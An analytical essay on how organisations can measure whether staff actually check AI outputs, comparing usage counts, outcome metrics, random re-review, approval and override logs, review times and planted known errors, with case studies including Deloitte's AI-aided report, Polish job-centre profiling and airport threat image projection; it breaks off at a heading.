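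Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold for accepting a theme did. People who saw a recommendation, with or without further help, accepted a theme on less evidence than people working unaided. Those who only explored the evidence had roughly the same threshold as the unaided group. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but no different threshold, so knowledge did not seem to prevent the shift.

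The experiment is weaker evidence than it might seem that fast reviewers are bad ones. The quicker group did no worse overall, the signal was a theme in a word puzzle and not an AI error, and the participants were members of the public. The experiment does show that the way a tool presents its advice can cause a large difference in throughput, and that this difference need not reflect how well people judge.

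Query counts may also favour employees who check the assistant's work. An employee who asks a question, asks for the source, and then follows up because the source looks wrong sends three queries, while a colleague who accepts the first answer sends one. Counts of finished outputs will tend to favour people who skip the check. A company that combines both counts in one activity score will find it hard to say whether a high score reflects checking or passive approval.

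### Lean and rich measures of use

Researchers in information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, met this problem long before workplace AI. Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995), in *Measuring System Usage*, noted that studies defined and measured use so differently that their findings were hard to compare. Burton-Jones and Straub (2006), in *Reconceptualizing System Usage*, sampled 48 articles and found 14 broad kinds of usage measure, from hours connected to the number of reports requested. Earlier studies of the link between how much people used a system and how well they performed had produced results ranging from strongly positive to negative.

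Burton-Jones and Straub thought the measures were partly to blame. They describe use as a person employing a system to do a task, and call a measure "lean" if it records only that use happened, or how much of it. A "rich" measure also covers the system's features, the user's state of mind or the task. Microsoft's count of active users is as lean as a measure can be. Its breakdown by application is slightly richer, because it shows which parts of the system people use, but not what they were trying to do or how much attention they paid.

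They tested the difference on accounting students at a university in the southern United States. In an exam worth 10% of their course grade, the students had 90 minutes to build a spreadsheet and recommend how a company should finance a purchase. Independent markers scored the work. Afterwards, the students reported how long they had spent, how absorbed they had been, and how much they had used features suited to the analysis, such as those for testing different assumptions. The researchers collected 171 usable questionnaires.

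| Measure of use | Link with exam score | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent (lean) | −0.29 | 9% |
| Absorption in the work (rich) | 0.42 | 18% |
| Use of features suited to the task (rich) | 0.47 | 22% |
| Both rich measures together | 0.51 | 26% |

Students who spent longer in Excel did worse on the exam. Burton-Jones and Straub do not read much into this, because the whole exam took place in Excel and the minutes measured time on the task as much as use of the software. A struggling student would also take longer. But an organisation with only the minutes would have concluded that using spreadsheets harms analysis, whereas the rich measures would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Self-reports are a weakness here, although recordings of 46 students' screens supported the conclusion from the rich measures.

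Gong and colleagues scored each query in MedTech's logs from 1 to 10 for its relevance to the employee's work. When branches halved the quota, total queries fell, but the number of non-repeated queries with the top score rose by 11.5 per employee a month.

Even a rich measure of use may not capture checking. The two rich measures in the spreadsheet experiment left about three-quarters of the variation in scores unexplained. Burton-Jones and Straub also deliberately define use as something to quantify, leaving out whether it was appropriate or good. Burton-Jones and Grange (2013) address the quality of use in *From Use to Effective Use*, arguing that organisations get the full benefit of a system only if people use it effectively, meaning in a way that helps achieve the purpose of using it. In their account, the user has to reach what the system represents without hindrance, obtain a faithful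 picture of the world from it, and act on that picture.

The hard part of using an AI assistant is getting an accurate account of the facts. Staff can easily obtain and act on a fluent letter that states the wrong payout. Reviewer B uses the tool without difficulty and acts on its output 1,000 times, but does not know which of the 1,000 letters describe the customer's policy correctly.

### Whether heavy users might still be better supervisors

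A defender of usage figures could still argue that, across a whole workforce, people who use AI more are probably better at supervising it, and this is quite plausible. Someone who has repeatedly seen an assistant invent policy numbers will check for them, while a colleague who has barely tried the tool may not know that it does this. Capable employees may also be the first to take up new tools. If heavier users are better supervisors, a high usage count is some evidence that an employee is a competent reviewer.

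The size of that shift matters, though. Suppose usage and d' had a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is about as strong as the link between minutes and scores in the spreadsheet experiment, but in the favourable direction. If both followed bell curves, an employee whose usage was one standard deviation above average would have about a 62% chance of above-average sensitivity, compared with 50% for a random employee. That would help a company decide where to look first for good reviewers, but it would be a poor reason to put a particular person in charge of approving medical reports, since nearly four in ten of these heavy users would have below-average sensitivity.

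A correlation between usage and checking would also have to hold under the conditions in which the company wants to use it. A correlation found among volunteers could disappear as soon as the company set a usage quota, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

To establish a link between usage and the ability to check AI outputs, a company would need each person's usage, catch rate and false-alarm rate on outputs whose correctness someone else had determined. The outputs would have to be similarly difficult for everyone, and the people compared would need to have the same kind of job and similar experience. Otherwise, senior staff might use the tool more and also know the subject better, and the company would wrongly attribute their better checking to usage.

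The samples would have to be fairly large. With 50 known errors among 1,000 letters, A's d' of 2.9 has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. With five errors among 100 letters, the margin would be roughly 1.4, too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 people if the measurements are perfect, and more if they are noisy.

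Few researchers have tried to measure the skill. Peh and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Lintner that found 16 scales of AI literacy, of which only three tested what people could do and the rest asked them to rate themselves. Peh and colleagues have not yet compared the results of their own test with supervisors' judgements of candidates' real work, which is the most important comparison here.

Even a solid correlation would not show that more use makes people better supervisors, since good supervisors may choose to use AI more. A company could find out by encouraging a randomly chosen half of its staff to use the tool more for several months, then comparing the two halves' d' on the same set of letters. The encouraged half might score higher because they had learned where the tool fails, or lower if Bainbridge was right that people lose skills they stop practising.

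## Judging supervision by the quality of finished work

Many critics of usage targets would rather measure results. If customers get correct letters on time and stop complaining, a manager may care little about how often staff opened the assistant. The usual measures are defects, rework, complaints, sales and cycle time (how long a job takes from start to finish).

Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, told SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff, that whether people use AI is a question about adoption, and that companies should judge performance by whether outcomes are getting better because of AI. Wesley Paterson, a management consultant, would ask whether decisions became faster, error rates fell and customers became happier. The cybersecurity company Mimecast applies a version of this to pay. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the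 time AI saves them*, reports that it gives staff no credit for how much they use AI or how many hours it saves, and ties bonuses partly to company-wide results. (It still sends managers regular reports on each employee's AI use.)

An organisation ultimately wants results, which are harder to inflate than activity. A MedTech salesperson could reach 200 queries by asking about air fryers, but those queries would not help sell a device to a hospital. Sales rose when the quota was lowered.

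Finished work can also cause problems that measures of time saved don't capture. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts using AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 minutes more than the first, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

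Lijo therefore reports time saved alongside the change in escaped errors, which are wrong outputs that pass review and reach their recipients. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to put right (18 ÷ 0.03). An organisation can compare that figure with the consequences of its own errors.

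Someone still has to decide which results are good. *Token-to-Work Efficiency Only Works When You Decide What Counts as Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) proposes counting the finished tasks per million tokens that pass checks for quality, accuracy and business acceptance. This is better than counting tokens, but if the acceptance check is a person clicking "approve", approving everything unread will produce a high score.

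### Better results with worse checking

Paterson's slogan is "Stop tracking activity. Start tracking capability." But his measures are all results, and results can improve while the staff's own capability declines. The reason is simple arithmetic:

escaped-error rate = AI's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI system gets 5% of an insurer's letters wrong and staff catch 80% of those errors, so 1.0% of all letters go out wrong. The insurer then switches to a better model that gets only 1% wrong, but staff relax and catch only 20% of the errors. The share of letters that go out wrong still falls, to 0.8%. Complaints fall and the work goes faster, although staff now miss four errors in five instead of one in five.

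This decline can be a sensible use of time rather than laziness. In Lijo's mathematical model, a sensible worker stops checking when another minute would take more time than it is likely to save. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to put right if it escapes. The worker should then check each draft for about nine minutes if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but for less than one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. The catch rate would fall from about 83% to 15%, while the escaped-error rate would stay at about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate fell below 0.85%, the worker should not check at all.

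The AI's error rate may rise without the staff knowing. If the insurer launches a new kind of policy, for example, the AI might get 20% of the letters about it wrong.

| Situation | AI's error rate | Catch rate | Wrong letters sent, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| New model, familiar policies | 1% | 20% | 8 |
| New model, unfamiliar policies | 20% | 20% | 160 |
| The same, if staff still caught 80% | 20% | 80% | 40 |

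The staff might become more careful once they saw more mistakes, but people who notice only one error in five will be slow to realise that anything has changed.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Lijo cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but which the AI handled badly. Consultants with the AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Too much trust in the AI would explain the lower accuracy, but Lijo points out that participants may also have checked little because the stakes were low.

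The insurer would probably soon notice 160 wrong letters per thousand, because customers read them and complain. This supports the use of outcome measures, but the argument is weaker where a single missed error does serious harm or where the recipient cannot tell that anything is wrong.

### Rare errors and late discoveries

Serious errors are often too rare to show who is checking. At the insurer, reviewer A catches 80% of errors and reviewer B catches 6%. If one draft in 2,000 would send a payout to the wrong person, and each reviewer handles 1,000 letters a quarter, A has about a 90% chance of letting no such error through in a quarter, and B has about a 62% chance. If the manager starts with odds of 3 to 1 that an employee is like A, a quarter with no such error getting through raises the odds only to a little over 4 to 1.

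Errors may also surface long after the work has been counted as a success. *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) describes a paper on AI's benefits by the consulting firm KPMG, which an investigation found to be full of invented material the year after it was published. By then, it may be hard to establish who approved the work or how closely they read it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI in research record what kind of human review each output received, how serious any defect was and how long it took to discover. These records would link an error to the review that missed it, but only after someone had found the error.

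### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare, such as pausing their payments. The contract was worth A$440,000, and Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's staff used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations, according to a Deloitte letter that the Department of Finance later released. Deloitte wrote that everyone on the team had taken training that covered the importance of checking AI outputs against their sources. The staff reviewed the material and corrected some errors, but missed others.

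The report that reached the government several times cited a nonexistent book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judge. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, note that the quotation was attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judgment that has no such paragraphs, and that the report misspelt the judge's name.

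The client had looked at the references too. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte twelve comments on them, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Nine were about broken links, three were about page numbers, and none were about whether a source existed.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors after publication. Deloitte learned of them from a newspaper's enquiry on 22 August, seven weeks after delivery. That evening it assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the newspaper asked about the judge's quotation. Deloitte then carried out a fuller review under its chief risk officer, which led it to correct the summary of the court case as well.

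Until the newspaper called, Deloitte would probably have done well on its ordinary measures. The firm had delivered on time, its staff had done their AI training, and the client had asked only for small formatting corrections. The contract tied the last payment to professional quality, but the client could use that clause only after discovering that the work was poor. In September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded that payment back, which was A$97,587, or about 22% of the fee.

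It is still unclear how well anyone checked the report. Deloitte's September letter described a review that caught some errors and missed others. In its October apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm has not said how many errors its reviewers corrected, so outsiders cannot calculate what share they caught.

Deloitte and the department say the recommendations still stand, while Rudge argues that nobody can trust them. So an organisation that counts defects has to decide beforehand whether an invented citation is a defect even when the conclusion still holds.

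According to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), the finance department asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere". According to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026), Western Australia sought a refund in October 2026 for another Deloitte report, on merging universities. Critics had flagged invented references, first in a Reddit post. Guardian Australia then found that two costs in the appendix added up to A$659 million, not the A$399 million given in the report.

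### Checking a random sample again

A company can look for undetected errors by having someone independent re-review a random sample of the work its staff have already accepted. If it also keeps the original AI drafts and a record of what reviewers changed, it can estimate their catch rate. For the insurer, this might work as follows:

1. In one quarter, staff review 10,000 AI-drafted letters. They accept 9,600 and change 400.
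2. A second reviewer compares the 400 original drafts with the customers' files and finds that 300 were wrong. The staff therefore caught 300 errors and made 100 needless changes.
3. The second reviewer checks 400 letters drawn at random from the 9,600 that staff accepted. Eight are wrong, or 2%. If the same is true of all 9,600, about 192 errors escaped.
4. The estimated catch rate is 300 ÷ (300 + 192), or about 61%.

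Dividing the 100 needless changes by the roughly 9,500 correct drafts gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. The company can therefore also calculate sensitivity, which is about 2.6 here.

The sample has to be random. If managers choose letters that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but they can't use the result to estimate how many errors the other letters contain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether researchers still understand work done by AI, lets auditors choose most cases by importance or risk but recommends selecting some at random so that trends are meaningful. The second reviewer should also receive accepted and rejected drafts mixed together and unlabelled, so that the first reviewer's decisions don't influence theirs.

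The main drawback is the time required. If each second check takes six minutes, twice as long as reviewer A's first check, the 800 checks above take 80 hours, compared with 500 hours for the original review at A's speed. The resulting estimate is still fairly rough, because eight errors is a small number. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 78%. Checking 1,600 accepted letters instead of 400 would narrow it to about 53% to 69% but increase the time for second checks to 200 hours. BCG, a consulting firm, advises companies to include review time in the business case for an AI system from the start, and they would have to include this second review as well.

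These figures also cover the whole team. If ten people share the work equally, the sample contains about 40 accepted letters from each, with less than one error per person on average, which is far too few to tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

Just finding out that something is wrong can take much less work. If a fraction *f* of outputs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one faulty output is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. *Comprehension Audits* calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of detecting a failure rate of 25%. At the insurer's 2% failure rate, the same chance would require 228 audits.

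Reviewers would have needed to check very few references to find a problem in Deloitte's report, which was produced under a A$440,000 contract. A later line-by-line check marked 46 of 140 entries in the final report's references for review. Some had trivial faults, such as a missing co-author, but for roughly half of the 46 the checker could not find the cited source. If one reference in six was untraceable, looking up 20 at random before delivery would have taken perhaps an afternoon and had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one.

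An error-free sample is weak evidence of a low error rate unless the sample is large. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. A company would need 352 consecutive AI drafts without an error to be 95% confident of having reached that level. The drafts would also have to come from the same kind of work, so 352 sound letters about car insurance would be little evidence of how well the AI handles a new travel policy.

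Second reviewers make mistakes too. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts judged 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science without knowing how each had been produced, and their agreement was only moderate to good (an average kappa of 0.67). Such mistakes are a serious problem when errors in the work are rare. If the insurer's second reviewer wrongly faulted just 1% of sound letters, about four of the eight errors in the sample would be false. If she missed a fifth of the real errors, there would be ten instead of eight, and the catch rate would be 56% instead of 61%. Having a third person settle the disputed letters would remove many of the false errors cheaply, but it would not find the errors that both reviewers missed.

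Random re-review is therefore best for common errors that a careful person can settle by looking at a file. The misdirected payouts occur in one draft in 2,000, so a sample of 400 accepted letters would have at least an 80% chance of containing none, even if nobody had checked the drafts. A company would probably have to plant some of these errors itself to learn whether staff would catch them.

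## Reading supervision from approvals, overrides and review time

Random re-review is slow and reveals little about individual reviewers. The insurer's software could instead record every approval and change each employee makes, and how long they have each letter open, at almost no extra cost. Supporters of activity logs argue that these records show how staff supervise real work as it happens, without a test.

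Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's AI models, calls on developers to invest in monitoring AI agents after release, because tests beforehand cannot show how people work with them. The same applies to an office. A log could show that a reviewer rushes through the last hour of every shift, or that a team stopped changing anything after a model upgrade. A quarterly re-review of a few hundred letters would probably miss both.

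### Approval rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, can run commands on a user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission first by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Claude Code can also set out a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans.

Anthropic concludes that many users approve commands by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe and routine. It published the figure to explain why an automated check was replacing the prompts, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of human approval. Reflex is plausible when a programmer gets dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, but careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. Suppose that ten commands in every 1,000 are dangerous. A careful user who rejects all ten, along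 with 20 harmless ones, approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but will usually let all ten dangerous commands through.

The 39% is no easier to interpret. A programmer may reject a plan because it would delete customer data, or because she has thought of something she likes better. The figure shows that users don't accept everything Claude Code proposes, but not whether the plans they rejected were worse than the ones they accepted. To judge approvals, someone has to know which items were bad, so Anthropic also ran a trial in which it showed 1,053 paid testers a planted dangerous command.

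The approval rate also depends on which commands produce a prompt, and users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. If a user who rejects 30 commands in 1,000 exempts 900 routine ones that she always approves, she sees only 100 prompts and still rejects 30. Her approval rate falls from 97% to 70%, although her judgement is the same. Changes in the rate over time are also hard to interpret. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or that different people were using it.

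The exemptions are better evidence. In June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If the log shows that a command ran under such a setting, nobody approved it beforehand. The user may still have watched it run, checked the result, or confined the agent to a sealed-off environment where it could do little damage.

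### Override rates

An override rate looks more promising, because someone who changes an output has at least done something to it. But reviewers A and B both changed 6% of the insurer's letters, and only A could tell wrong ones from sound ones. The formula for the override rate shows how this can happen:

override rate = (AI's error rate × catch rate) + (share of correct outputs × false-alarm rate)

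A's override rate is 5% × 80% plus 95% × 2.1%, or 6%. B's is 5% × 6% plus 95% × 6%, which is also 6%. Even if the insurer knows the AI's error rate, it can't calculate how often a reviewer catches errors from the override rate alone, because that rate also depends on how often the reviewer overrides the AI when it is right. A 6% override rate could come from a reviewer who catches every error or from one who catches none.

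A very low override rate is more informative. Even if every change a reviewer makes is correct, the share of errors she catches cannot exceed her override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If 5% of the drafts she receives are wrong and she changes only 1% of them, she has caught at most a fifth of the errors. The insurer can calculate this limit without checking her individual decisions if it has a good estimate of the AI's error rate from another source.

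Banks have dealt with this for years, because their analysts can override the credit ratings that statistical models propose. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) tries to work out how many overrides a bank should expect, given how often its model errs. It also lists restrictions that banks may impose on overrides, such as allowing only downgrades or only large changes. Under a downgrade-only rule, an analyst who thinks a borrower deserves a better rating has to leave the model's rating in place, and the log records her as agreeing with it.

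### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The system scored 24 items, eight from existing records and 16 from answers that a counsellor entered during an interview. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, for which most job centres offered almost nothing. Counsellors could change the result if they disagreed.

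Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to job-centre directors. According to the letter, counsellors had changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once.

This looks like passive approval, and some of it probably was. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. But staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Counsellors who altered a profile had to type a justification, the ministry could see the change, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all such changes. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, so accepting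 a result did not necessarily mean agreeing with it. *How context matters* (2025) notes that earlier research on this kind of oversight had concentrated on people's cognitive limitations. In Poland, the effort and risk of disagreeing may have mattered just as much.

The override rate also missed most of the counsellors' influence, because they could use their judgement, well or badly, when entering the answers from which the computer calculated the result. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, and none of its 22 possible answers covered homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she entered "too much competition" if the problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was personal hygiene.

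Working out from the 0.58% what share of errors counsellors caught requires knowing how many profiles were wrong. If one in ten was wrong, counsellors corrected at most 6% of the errors by changing the result. If one in 200 was wrong, they could have corrected them all. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law what data the system used.

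### Grading overrides afterwards

Researchers can sometimes find out later which overrides were right. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) did this for the Swedish employment service, where an algorithm recommends that a jobseeker either search alone or join a support programme, and a caseworker decides. The data covered 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so different caseworkers saw similar people.

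If support goes to those who need it most, the people left to search for work alone should be those who find it easily. The caseworkers' changes lowered the employment rate in that group by 1.3 percentage points compared with following the algorithm strictly, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The changes also reduced employment overall. A manager who treated frequent overrides as a sign of independent judgement would have encouraged worse decisions. Rambjer does not blame poor judgement alone. When caseworkers recorded that they had overruled the algorithm because someone was likely to find work anyway, they did better than chance at picking such people, so other overrides may have served other aims.

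*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied American child-welfare workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports to refer for investigation. The system sometimes miscalculated the score. By later comparing the displayed scores with the correct ones, the researchers found that workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong. However, workers still referred 57% of the cases that the system had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation.

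The Swedish and American logs both recorded people departing from a computer's recommendation. Finding out whether those departures helped required employment records in one case and corrected scores in the other. An organisation that has only the log can't tell whether the departures helped, however detailed the log is.

Written reasons give a supervisor more to check than a count of overrides. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. They justified departing from a score by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and to particular risk factors. A supervisor could check whether that criticism was fair in a given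 case. But people can also produce a good reason after making a decision on other grounds, and Poland's experience suggests that requiring reasons only from those who disagree will discourage disagreement. Asking for reasons on a random selection of approvals as well would spread the burden more fairly.

### Review time

Review time can provide clearer proof than approvals or overrides that nobody checked. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs over a minute to read a 300-word letter. If a reviewer approves the letter four seconds after it first appears, she has not read it, let alone compared it with the customer's file.

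A short recorded review time doesn't always mean that the reviewer skipped the check. She may have read a letter in another window or watched a colleague prepare it, and some checks need only a glance at one figure. The company therefore has to work out the shortest time in which someone could do the required check, and record time everywhere the check could be done. For a one-line computer command, that minimum may be a second or two, so review times will reveal very little.

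The Polish interviews, for example, were suspiciously short. In December 2014 they lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% took four minutes at most, which leaves an average of no more than 15 seconds to ask a question, hear the answer and match it to a list. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not ask some questions directly. Interviews with staff support this inference, showing that some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer.

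A long review time does not prove that the reviewer checked the AI's work effectively. She may have been on the telephone, or she may have read the output without knowing enough to recognise a mistake. In the word-puzzle experiment, the slower group was not significantly more accurate than the faster one.

Averages make this worse. If a reviewer approves 39 letters in five seconds each and leaves the fortieth open for almost two hours over lunch, her average is three minutes a letter, the same as careful reviewer A's. A company that wants to use review time should look at the share of items reviewed in less than the minimum time and ignore the average.

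### Interruptions

Someone supervising an AI agent can let it work without asking permission and stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that experienced users did both more often than new users. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns (the work that follows each user message), compared with about 5% for new users.

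Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it matters. This is a sensible way to supervise software work, since a programmer can test the result and undo most mistakes. Experienced users may catch more errors while reading fewer prompts if they have learned where the agent tends to fail. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, describes the rise in interruptions as slight.

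Other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings made beginners more likely to approve each step. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may also have behaved differently from the start.

Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a message from a novice set off about five actions on average, and one from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users less often, about 0.75 times. The comparison is rough, because the later study rated how well people understood their task and the earlier one counted their sessions, but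 it shows that which group appears to interrupt more can depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action.

People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors. The February study had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
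| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only the first of these clearly involves correcting the agent, and even it includes cases where people supplied a fact they had forgotten to mention. The table also combines new and experienced users, so it cannot show whether the extra interruptions were corrections.

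Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reasonably presents this as people stepping in less because they needed to less. But a rise in interventions can also be read favourably, as a sign of active monitoring, so the number of interventions is weak evidence for either conclusion. Judging whether users supervise well would require knowing in which turns Claude was going wrong, and how often people stopped it in those turns and in the others.

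### If override rates became targets

A company worried about passive approval might require each reviewer to change a minimum share of outputs. Suppose the insurer sets the minimum at 6%, and then a better model reduces the AI's errors to ten letters in 1,000. A reviewer has to change 60 of every 1,000 letters to meet the target, so at least 50 of those changes will be needless. Reviewer B, who rewords letters at random, already meets the target and has no reason to start reading them.

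A maximum rate of changes would do more harm. If 50 letters in 1,000 are wrong and the company lets staff change only 1%, at least 40 wrong letters will reach customers. Few companies would write down such a rule, but Poland's on-screen warnings and compulsory justifications probably had a similar effect.

Polish job centres also show how readily staff respond to a rewarded figure. Centres with better employment results received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about "picking raisins", which meant giving training to motivated people who already had good prospects, because that raised the centre's results. Reviewers could similarly meet an override quota by changing a comma in every seventeenth letter, or a minimum review time by leaving each letter open for a minute while doing something else.

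Logs are safer for choosing whose work to re-review first. If about 50 of the 1,000 letters an employee handled were probably wrong and she changed none, the insurer knows that she let nearly all of those errors through and should recheck her letters first. A colleague who changed 60 may be as good as A or as bad as B, and the insurer will have to compare some of his letters with the customers' files to find out which.

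## Planting known errors to measure how many are caught

Airport security has the same problem as the insurer with its rare misdirected payouts. So few passengers carry bombs that a baggage screener could work for decades without seeing one, and nobody could tell from her record whether she would notice it. Airports therefore add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

Some researchers want to test how well people supervise AI by placing known mistakes among real outputs and checking whether the supervisor catches them. Because the tester already knows which outputs contain planted errors, nobody has to re-review thousands of outputs to find the wrong ones. The tester can also include kinds of error that might otherwise turn up once in several years.

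Asking people how well they check is a poor substitute for planting known errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible fault, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone wrong.

### Imaginary weapons in real bags

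The airport method, called threat image projection, adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. She also gets a message if she doesn't respond to a fictional weapon in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

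The system records each projected image as caught or missed, and the catch rate becomes the screener's score. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners at many European airports who fall below a minimum score must take extra training and pass a test before they can go back to screening X-ray images.

It is fair to ask whether the scores are good enough for that. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They first measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. To do this, they split each screener's results at random into two halves and checked whether people who scored well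 in one half also scored well in the other. A standard formula then gives the reliability of a longer test:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. If 50 images give a reliability of 0.5, 100 images give 0.67 and 200 give 0.8. The formula matched the airport's data well, so the researchers could calculate how many images each screener would need to see:

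| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images needed per screener (average) | Range over eight half-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 | 93–189 |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about a person | 214 | 159–324 |
| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about a person | 481 | 357–728 |

Screeners saw about 345 projected images per half-year on average, which was usually enough for 0.8 but not for 0.9. The number needed rose over the four years because the average catch rate climbed to around 90%, leaving little difference between screeners to measure. It is unclear from the data whether screeners became better at finding weapons or just got to know the images.

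Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with covert tests, in which auditors try to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85% of items. The scores are therefore modestly related to real detection. Screeners also did better on projected images than in covert tests, so someone who catches 90% of projected weapons will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

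Hofer and Schwaninger set three conditions for using the scores to judge individuals. An airport should pool enough of each person's results, use a large library of images that represents what screeners have to find, and allow for how difficult each image is. A gun is harder to recognise end-on, under a laptop or in a cluttered bag, so a screener who happens to get several such images will score lower than an equally good colleague. One simple measure of an image's difficulty is how often screeners missed it when it appeared.

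An office could not easily plant 125 errors per person. If 2% of letters contained a planted error, someone who reviews 1,000 letters a quarter would need more than a year and a half to see that many. But fewer are needed when people differ more. Airport screeners have all passed the same selection and training, so an insurer's reviewers may differ more than they do. If reviewer A catches 80% of errors and reviewer B catches 6%, the insurer could tell them apart with fewer than 125 planted errors.

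### Reliance drills

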